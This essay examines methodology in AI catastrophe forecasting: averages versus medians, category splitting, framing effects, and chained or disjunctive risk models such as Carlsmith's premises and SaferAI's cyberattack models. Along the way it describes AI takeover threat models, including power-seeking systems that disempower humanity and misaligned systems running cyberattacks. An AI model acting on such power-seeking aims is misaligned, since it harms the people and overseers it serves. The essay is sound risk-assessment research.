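The published figures for catastrophe are averages, which a minority of very high answers can raise. Suppose 17 of the 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks thought losses had already passed the threshold and answered 100%, while the other 67 answered 1%. The average would be 21%, the same as in the survey, but the median would be 1%.

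The paper doesn't report medians for catastrophe, but its confidence intervals indicate how widely the answers varied. If all 120 experts on dangerous capabilities answered, an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, more than the average of 21.5%. For weapons and cyberattacks, the standard deviation is about 29 points. Answers can't fall below 0%, so a spread that wide suggests many low answers and some very high ones. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. The individual answers are in a public dataset, so other researchers can calculate the medians.

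High answers aren't necessarily wrong, and an average is a reasonable summary for someone who can't tell which experts to trust. But "experts judge the risk to be 21%" suggests that the panel agreed, which it probably didn't. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* also wrongly describes a chart of these figures as showing the percentage of experts who chose "catastrophic". A figure of 21.5% means that experts gave that level an average of 21.5 points out of 100.

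People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Of the 826 experts invited or nominated, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through the public form. Experts also rated severity only for the risks they had chosen as their own field, and people who specialize in a risk are likely to take it seriously. Saeri and colleagues list both problems among the study's limitations.

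One question went to all 272 experts, who picked up to three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralization second with 23.5%, so their high rankings don't depend only on specialists in those risks. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but 20th on severity, which suggests that experts outside the field worried about it more than the specialists did, or that the severity scale didn't capture what worried people about it.

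The answers may also reflect real concern, since many experts gave detailed reasons for them. One extrapolated from tests of how long a task AI systems can complete, and expected that by 2030 they would reliably do software work that takes a person 40 to 80 hours. The expert argued that this would be enough for a system with the wrong goals to carry out a sustained cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A tendency to divide probability equally among the options doesn't explain arguments like this, though an expert with a good argument for worrying could still be unsure whether it supports a probability of 5% or 20%.

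The experts' concern may also be partly about dangers that exist without AI. In a comment on Slattery's forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if the survey had asked about all sources of risk. If they wouldn't, experts may be associating existing dangers with AI because people now use it in almost everything. For example, an expert who expects $100 billion in cybercrime losses might count all of them, including those that would have happened without AI. One expert asked in the comments whether to count all the harm from a biased system or only the harm beyond what people would suffer without AI.

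The low threshold and the uneven answers have the most direct support, because they appear in the experts' comments and the confidence intervals. A tendency towards equal shares is plausible, especially for the lowest averages, but a survey with a single scale can't distinguish it from real uncertainty.

### How finely the survey divides the risks

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that categories as broad as weapons and cyberattacks may hide important distinctions. They decided against finer categories because these would have overburdened the experts, who already had to judge two scenarios for each risk, along with how vulnerable and responsible various groups and industries were.

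The headline "18 of 24" depends on this choice. Suppose an expert believes that cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons each have a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that only one of them can. With w at 0.3 and five levels, the expert would rate a single row covering all three at 20.7%. If each had its own row, the expert would rate each at 10.9%, for a total of 32.7%. All three rows would be above the 10% line even though the expert believes each probability is below it, and a panel of such experts would change "18 of 24" to "20 of 26".

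The definitions also vary in detail. The definition of dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest probability of catastrophe, lists eight capabilities: deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. It also includes harm that could come from malicious people, from systems with the wrong goals or from a malfunction. An expert who reads it sees many ways a catastrophe could happen, including some they may not otherwise have considered.

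A long list of examples doesn't guarantee a high rating, however. The definition of toxic content also has about eight, including hate speech, extremism and pornography, but this risk isn't in the top five. Competitive dynamics is in the top five, with a severity score as high as that of dangerous capabilities, although its definition describes a single process and lists no particular disasters. The content of the examples probably matters more than their number. Experts can easily imagine weapons development killing a million people, but profanity is unlikely to remind them of a catastrophe they had overlooked.

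## Other AI surveys and forecasts in which the question was worded or divided differently

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI experts either a short or a longer list of risks covering the same events, then compared their likelihood estimates. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that framing effects may have influenced their experts, but they didn't test for any. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts how exposure to different safety arguments changed their views, which is closer to testing how reminders affect judgments than how categories do.

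Other surveys have varied the cause of catastrophe named in the question, the examples in a definition or the format of the answer. Their evidence is indirect, and it is strongest where researchers randomly assigned the versions.

### AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. Its October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that each respondent answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The survey also asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good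 to extremely bad.

| Question | Mean and median, 2022 | Mean and median, 2023 | Answered 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 15.7%, 5% | 16.2%, 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 20.5%, 10% | 19.4%, 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | Not asked | 14.4%, 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", one of five outcomes | 14%, 5% | 9%, 5% | 38% |

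Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, but in both years the group asked about it gave higher probabilities than the group asked about extinction from AI in general. This resembles the conjunction fallacy, although no respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question.

The medians exaggerate the effect. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, but that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 5.5, calculated from the published standard deviations). The difference is probably real but small compared with the disagreement among respondents.

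It also isn't a clean test of dividing a risk into parts, since the survey didn't ask separately about misuse or any other route. Naming loss of control may have helped people imagine how extinction could happen. If another group had estimated the risk from all the remaining routes, any average above zero would have put the total even further above the 16.2% for AI in general.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that it asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. The one version of the question that briefly named a mechanism produced higher estimates, though a full threat model might have produced different answers.

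The five-outcome question comes closer to testing the effect of answer format. An "extremely bad" outcome is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and the question was conditional on very advanced AI existing. Both differences should have raised the answers, but in 2023 the mean was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the single question. A tendency to divide probability equally among the options (20% each for five outcomes, 50% each for two) could explain this.

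Under the weighted-average formula, the gap of 7.2 points implies a w of 0.24. With that weight, the formula allows no answer below 12% to the single question, but at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less. In 2022 the gap was only 1.7 points, which implies a w of about 0.06. The format may therefore have affected some respondents, but it can't have affected all of them in the way the formula describes. Question order could also matter, since the extinction question came at the end of the survey.

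### All tasks and all occupations

The same surveys produced a much larger difference on automation. One random group estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In 2023, the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

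Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differed. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Random assignment rules out a difference between the groups as the explanation, but it can't separate the effects of the word "occupation", the missing instruction and the earlier questions.

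If the earlier questions were responsible, detail made an event seem further off. Full automation requires machines to master every job, so thinking about a difficult job is a reason to expect a delay. More detail could have the opposite effect on forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because a catastrophe could happen by any one route, and thinking about another route is a reason to expect it sooner.

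Respondents also extrapolated from progress in their own area of AI. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace and colleagues report a median extrapolation of 19 years to human-level performance. This is much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations, but each extrapolation covered only one area and did not account for any acceleration.

The answer format had a large effect too. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 34 years, while the second group gave the same chance within 17 years. Because the groups were random and considered the same event, this is a cleaner demonstration that the form of a question affects AI experts' answers. But the two formats didn't differ in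 how finely they divided the question.

### An added example and an "other" option

AI Impacts also tested the effect of detail in a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. The definition of such research listed four examples for half of the respondents and added a fifth, reducing bias in AI models, for the other half. Among 1,329 people, the extra example made no significant difference, and the estimated effect was close to zero (0.03 standard deviations). This agrees with the car experiments, in which more detail within a branch hardly changed people's answers. However, the question was about priorities rather than likelihood, and AI researchers already know that AI can be biased.

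Another part of the survey listed eleven worrying scenarios, and 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each deserved. They could also add an "other" scenario, but only 115 did. Three quarters of these respondents thought their addition deserved substantial or extreme concern. Some who added nothing may have thought the list was complete, while others may just have wanted to finish the survey.

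According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, about half the respondents saw a list of everyday AI risks before any question mentioned extinction. Comparing the two halves' answers to the five-outcome question would be a better test of whether reading a list of named risks changes the probability people give to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the FAQ, written in late 2025, still described the results as "coming soon".

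### Five scenarios for an existential catastrophe

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how probable it was that each of several scenarios had been the cause. They published the 75 responses in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. The form had five named scenarios and an "other" option:

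- a single hostile AI system quickly takes over the world
- many AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about
- AI contributes to a catastrophic war between humans
- people deliberately misuse AI outside such a war

An equal split among the six options would give each 16.7%. The mean for each named scenario was between 15% and 18%, and the mean for "other" was 25%. The medians were 10% to 12.5% for the named scenarios and 20% for "other". The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three scenarios, which all involve AI systems with the wrong goals, and an equal split would also give those three 50%.

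Individual answers were much less even. Every option received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 96% of respondents gave at least one option 10% or less. Averages can be close to an equal split even if no respondent leans towards one. For example, if six equal-sized groups were each certain of a different scenario, every scenario would average 16.7%.

The low answers also limit how strong the pull could have been. The lowest answer the weighted-average formula allows here is w/6, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, so w was at most 0.3 for them. A w of 0.3 could still have a noticeable effect. For example, someone with that w who believes there is a 50% chance that the cause was AI systems with the wrong goals would give the three scenarios a total of 50%. If the designers had combined the three into one row, leaving four rows, the same person would have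 answered 42.5%.

The respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and this low confidence could have strengthened the pull. The survey's designers also acknowledge that the scenarios weren't fully mutually exclusive, although they tried to write descriptions that didn't overlap.

People in the fault-tree studies gave the catch-all category too little probability, but these researchers gave "other" more than any named scenario. Most of the scenarios they described in their comments had no public write-up. Specialists in a new field may know that their lists are incomplete, though nobody can say whether 20% or 25% is enough to cover what is missing.

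The survey may also show how adding scenarios to a list affects the probability experts give each one. Takeover by a single AI system was the best-known scenario when many of the respondents entered the field, and most of the others became prominent only in the roughly four years before the survey's publication. By 2020, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the single-system takeover. They may have done so because of new arguments, or because assigning probability to the new scenarios left less for this one. An equal split gives each option 50% when the list has one named scenario and "other", compared with 16.7% when it has six options.

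### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists who have made unusually accurate short-term predictions. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

They gave separate probabilities for human extinction from several causes and from all causes together. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 were:

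| Cause of extinction | Median probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.0043% |
| Total of these three | 0.46% |
| Any cause | 1% |

The list of causes is incomplete, so although the parts add up to less than half of the whole, this isn't necessarily superadditive judgment. The organizers asked about engineered and natural pathogens in a separate survey, because detailed discussion of them could be dangerous, and did not ask about some other causes at all.

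Median estimates for individual causes don't have to add up to the median estimate for the total, even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters each expect a 1% chance of extinction, and each attributes all of it to a different cause. The median is 1% for the total and 0% for every cause. A proper test would compare each person's total with the sum of their own estimates for a list of causes that covers every possibility.

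The organizers also asked for the chance of extinction from AI assuming that very advanced AI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% without the assumption. Someone who gave both answers would have to think such AI had at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by then, even if they saw no risk without it. Some forecasters may have believed that, while others may have found extinction easier to imagine once the question described a world with advanced AI. This is only a rough check, because the same group's median in the main tournament was 0.38%, which would raise the limit to 38%.

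#### Percentages and odds

In a related survey of college graduates, the researchers varied how people expressed the probability of extinction from AI. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Another group first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is roughly 750,000 times lower.

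Both versions had the same number of risks, so the difference didn't come from splitting categories. At least among the public, changing how a question is presented can affect answers more than splitting categories plausibly could. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the "1 in X" format, because both changed together. The examples may have served as anchors, and percentages may have encouraged people to choose a whole number.

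AI Impacts doubts that the 5% median in its survey came from researchers who believed the probability was much lower. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and had to answer in whole percentages would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI also gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. These are good reasons to expect a smaller effect among AI researchers, but nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

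Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters need answer options fine enough to distinguish between very small probabilities. They recommended training people to judge probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where the true values are known.

#### Specialists and superforecasters

The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Grace and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. Fifteen specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75%. All three groups forecast the same event, so differences in wording or categories can't directly explain the gap.

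The difference between the experts and the superforecasters may be partly due to who participated. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material also listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Both groups could read these estimates, but the experts may have stayed closer to them or already held similar views.

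The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, so the superforecasters' record doesn't show which group is right. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

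### Newer panels and surveys

Who answers a question can matter more than its wording. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three quarters of the volunteer forecasters, who were mostly junior AI professionals, gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% of researchers gave a chance of 10% or more on a similar question.

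*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted AI Impacts' extinction question for an audience at Harvard. The average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the organizers had added a phrase about "unimpeded" AI development and replaced free answers with ranges, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. The comparison can't show how much each difference mattered.

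The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same people repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In one question, panelists divided 100% among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave rapid progress 23% and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. These answers differ from an equal split of 33% each, but the format could still have raised the figure for an outcome that panelists thought unlikely.

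*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out a more basic problem with that question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. A panelist certain of moderate progress might still expect 20% of the others to call it rapid. They would answer 20%, and the institute would report this as a 20% chance of rapid progress.

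*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which LEAP panelists judged the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, both from any cause and from AI. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI.

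These panelists rated a catastrophe from AI as less likely than a catastrophe from any cause, which is consistent. Unlike AI Impacts' respondents, who each saw one extinction question, they answered both questions and could compare their answers. But the survey had no question about catastrophes without AI, so we can't tell whether the estimates for the parts would add up to the estimate for the whole. Some panelists also argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine, so for them "a catastrophe from AI" covers almost all catastrophes.

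The next table shows how different the events in these surveys are.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, after slow or rapid AI progress | 2030 | Median 0.08% (slow), 1% (rapid) |
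| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP 2026 | The same | 2100 | Median 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 Delphi study | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The Delphi figure for 2030 is more than 20 times LEAP's figure for rapid progress, but the events aren't comparable, because 10% of the world's population is about 800 million people. On a more comparable LEAP question, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Assuming such an event happens, the experts gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. They also gave a 25% chance for 2031. If that figure also assumes the event happens, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16%.

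LEAP's experts put the chance of a harmful event of any kind at about 16%, while the Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 17 other risks at least 10% each. Dividing AI risk into 24 rows could explain the higher Delphi estimates, but so could other differences between the studies. LEAP asked about a single event, while the Delphi study let losses build up over five years, counted ten kinds of harm and assumed no new safeguards. The most important difference is that the LEAP figures are medians and the Delphi figures are means. In AI Impacts' survey, the mean for extinction from AI was more than three times the median, a larger ratio than that between 21.5% and 16%.

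## Risk models that multiply many steps

Splitting a category into more rows tends to raise its total probability, while splitting a threat model into more steps tends to lower it. If an expert answers 80% for each of ten steps, the probability of the whole chain is

0.8¹⁰ = 0.11, or 11%.

If someone describes the same chain in five steps and the expert still answers 80% for each, the result is 33%. Each step now covers two of the old ones, so a consistent expert would have lowered each answer to 64%.

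The number of steps can matter even if the expert's answers do change. Each step is a yes-or-no question, so the weighted-average formula pulls each answer towards one half. The table shows the results for an invented expert who believes that a chain has a 6.25% chance of happening and that all its steps are equally likely. The pull, w, is 0.15, as in the question about Sunday's weather.

| Steps in the chain | Belief for each step | Answer for each step | Product of the answers |
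|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 28.8% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 8 | 70.7% | 67.6% | 4.4% |
| 16 | 84.1% | 79.0% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an estimate that is too high when there are few steps and too low when there are many. The estimate is correct only when each step has a 50% probability.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to catastrophe into six premises. On this route, people build AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, lose control of them, and are permanently disempowered by 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*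 (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
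| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | About 5% | 1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

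The superforecasters' overall figure was about five times the product of their medians. We would expect such a gap if multiplying steps makes an estimate too low, but using medians can also produce one even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One answers 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the last 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

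The superforecasters also answered two broader questions. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six premises. Part of the difference must come from the extra 130 years, and the second question also covered catastrophes that don't fit Carlsmith's premises.

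The number of steps can't explain why Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed, since both judged the same six premises. The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiplied to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, they multiplied to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%. The superforecasters thought dangerous systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, but expected people to contain them. Carlsmith points out that the last premise is largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record may matter little.

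To see whether the number of premises mattered, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number made no difference, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep the versions consistent. The probabilities assigned to the premises mattered much more. The result was about 1% with low but plausible probabilities and about 40% with high ones.

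### Transformative AI by 2043

A longer chain can produce a very small probability even when no single step looks unlikely. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance at 0.4%. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, a much higher bar than expensive AI that outperforms people. They list the steps in software, hardware, and politics and society that they consider necessary, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply these probabilities.

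Multiplying eight steps at 50% each gives about 0.4%, as does multiplying 25 steps at 80% each. The result is therefore reliable only if each step is necessary and the probabilities given to the later steps are sound. If new evidence doubled the probabilities of three steps, the result would rise from 0.4% to 3.2%. Progress in AI since June 2023 could raise the probabilities of several steps at once.

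Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that their method draws attention to the many futures in which humanity completes only some of the necessary steps. Any of these steps could fail, so a list of them is also a detailed list of reasons the event might not happen. Under support theory, such a list should lower the judged probability of the event, whether or not people had been neglecting those reasons.

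### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this style of estimation in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Trump won the nomination. That doesn't prove 2% was a bad forecast, but the gap between 25% and 74% suggests that Silver's figures for the later stages didn't account for what success in the earlier ones would reveal.

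Yudkowsky thinks the most important error is failing to adjust the probabilities of later stages enough when assuming that the earlier ones happened. He thinks people make this error even when they know they should use conditional probabilities, because it is hard to imagine how surprised they would be if the early stages really happened.

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. Either companies and governments are bad at controlling AI, and each of five steps to a catastrophe has a 90% chance, or they are good at it, and each step has a 30% chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true should give any single step 60%. Multiplying 60% five times gives 8%, but the correct probability of the whole chain is

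½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ = 0.30, or 30%.

If the first four steps have happened, control is almost certainly bad, so the probability of the fifth is 89%. An expert who gives the fifth step 60% has estimated it without taking the first four into account.

Yudkowsky also objects that people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially reluctant to write 95%. Finally, analysts often treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

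Multiplying the probabilities is still correct as long as each one takes the earlier events into account. Carlsmith, who discusses the same biases, adds that some outcomes do require many events. A single estimate can hide those requirements, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an "egregious example". Kaufman replied that all its probabilities were conditional. Kaufman had left out alternative paths on purpose because one path seemed far more likely than the rest, and wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. That is fair, since one election and a dispute about cryonics can't show how often multiplying probabilities misleads people.

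The opposite danger is the conjunction fallacy, in which a vivid story makes a catastrophe seem too likely. The same expert might overestimate the probability of an AI takeover when it is told as one continuous story and underestimate it when the story is split into ten separate questions. Carlsmith had a related doubt about the power-seeking argument, which felt like "a very specific way things could go", and suspected that predictions of that type usually turn out wrong.

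### Lists of alternative routes

Carlsmith calls the product of the six premises a lower bound, even on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI alone, because a chain covers only one route. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second premise. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland suspects that Carlsmith's framing leads readers to estimates that are too low. Carlsmith asks what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, but one could also ask what must happen for humanity to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland mentions a similar concern from the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to see the risk as a set of alternative routes to catastrophe.

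A catastrophe can look unlikely or likely depending on whether a model multiplies the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for safety. Suppose an expert assigns 80% to every condition. If a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, its probability is 33%. If safety requires five things to go right, the probability of safety is 33% and that of a catastrophe is 67%. With ten conditions, the probability of a catastrophe is 11% under the first framing and 89% under the second. Experts may disagree about AI risk partly because they disagree about which outcome requires many conditions.

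In 2018 Kaj Sotala made the case for listing alternative routes. An AI system could become dangerous in several different ways, and any one of them might be enough for a catastrophe, so a good argument against one scenario says little about the total risk. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one leads to a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that small overestimates accumulate over a long list of routes, just as small underestimates accumulate over a long chain in Yudkowsky's problem. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each have a combined chance of 9.6%. With w at 0.15, an expert who believes each route has a 1% chance would answer 8.4% for each, which raises the total to 58%.

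An analyst who ignores shared causes will underestimate a long chain and overestimate a long list. In the example with good and bad control of AI, treating the steps as independent made the chain look too unlikely. Now suppose there is a list of five routes, each with a 20% chance if control is bad and no chance if it is good. Each route has a 10% chance overall, and treating them as independent gives a total of 41%. The correct total is 34%, because the routes tend to be dangerous in the same circumstances.

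### The SaferAI models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organization, has made the most detailed attempt to combine steps and routes for AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

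They began with existing lists of attackers (from hobbyists to the most capable states), targets and types of attack, which give 560 possible combinations. They then removed unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target, along with near-duplicates and attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and consulted four cybersecurity experts on the final list, which ranges from amateur phishing to state espionage.

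Each model estimates yearly damage as

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 10 groups each make 50 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 4% chance of success, and each success causes $200,000 in damage, so the expected damage is $4 million a year.

The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of the steps in an attack. Murray and colleagues take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue with 14 types of step, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. Experts estimate the probability of each step, assuming the previous one succeeded. The questions cover AI systems of different abilities and are based on the hardest task each system can complete in a test of hacking skills.

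The designers guarded against some of the errors Yudkowsky describes. They left out steps that an attacker could skip and steps whose failure another step already covered. Where attackers have a choice of methods, the model can include them as alternatives. To save time, the team didn't ask experts to re-estimate steps that had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. This also prevents experts who are reluctant to write 95% from lowering the estimates for those steps. Leaving out these re-estimates has little effect, since AI could raise the probability of such a step by at most 18% in relative terms.

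Murray and colleagues give arguments for and against dividing a model into finer steps. A narrow question is easier to answer, and separate steps show where a defence would help most. But an expert who judges a broad step can draw on a general sense of how often it succeeds, including by methods nobody has listed. Once the designer names particular methods, the estimate leaves out the others. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer narrow questions, so their combined answers might not describe any attack that could happen. The team stopped dividing a step when choosing its parts seemed likely to add more error than the division would remove.

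#### What happens to attacks outside the models

Risk modellers can represent unlisted routes with a "leak" term, which works like a catch-all category. With a leak of probability L, the chance that at least one route succeeds becomes

1 − (1 − L) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Murray and colleagues set the leak, L, to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they haven't included every route. This may matter little for a common attack. If the listed routes have a 4% chance of success and the leak is 1%, the total is about 5%. For a rare disaster, the leak could easily be larger than the combined probability of all the listed routes.

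The models also omit whole scenarios, because choosing common attacks tends to exclude new combinations, such as an AI agent that uses a new kind of computer worm against self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues think this may be justified for forecasts of the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk. The argument is weaker for longer forecasts. Murray and colleagues also say that entirely new threats would need a different method and that extreme losses from known attacks need separate models.

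The nine models therefore don't add up to the total risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks. The team often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it, so the models covered fewer attacks in more detail. A reader who treats the sum of the nine as the total is assuming that every other attack has a probability of zero.

In one check, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can spot a wrong number, although only one person was tested. It doesn't show that the expert would notice a missing route, which people failed to do with fault trees.

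### Language models as estimators

Estimating every step takes people a long time. A model of ransomware attacks on small companies had ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of AI ability, so each of the nine experts faced 50 questions, followed by a second round. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues instead asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists.

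They compared human and language model estimates for the ransomware scenario. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates for numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these three quantities, making each one 70% lower would make the damage estimate 97% lower. In the full risk model, the human estimates of how much AI increased the risk were in some cases more than ten times higher than the language model's.

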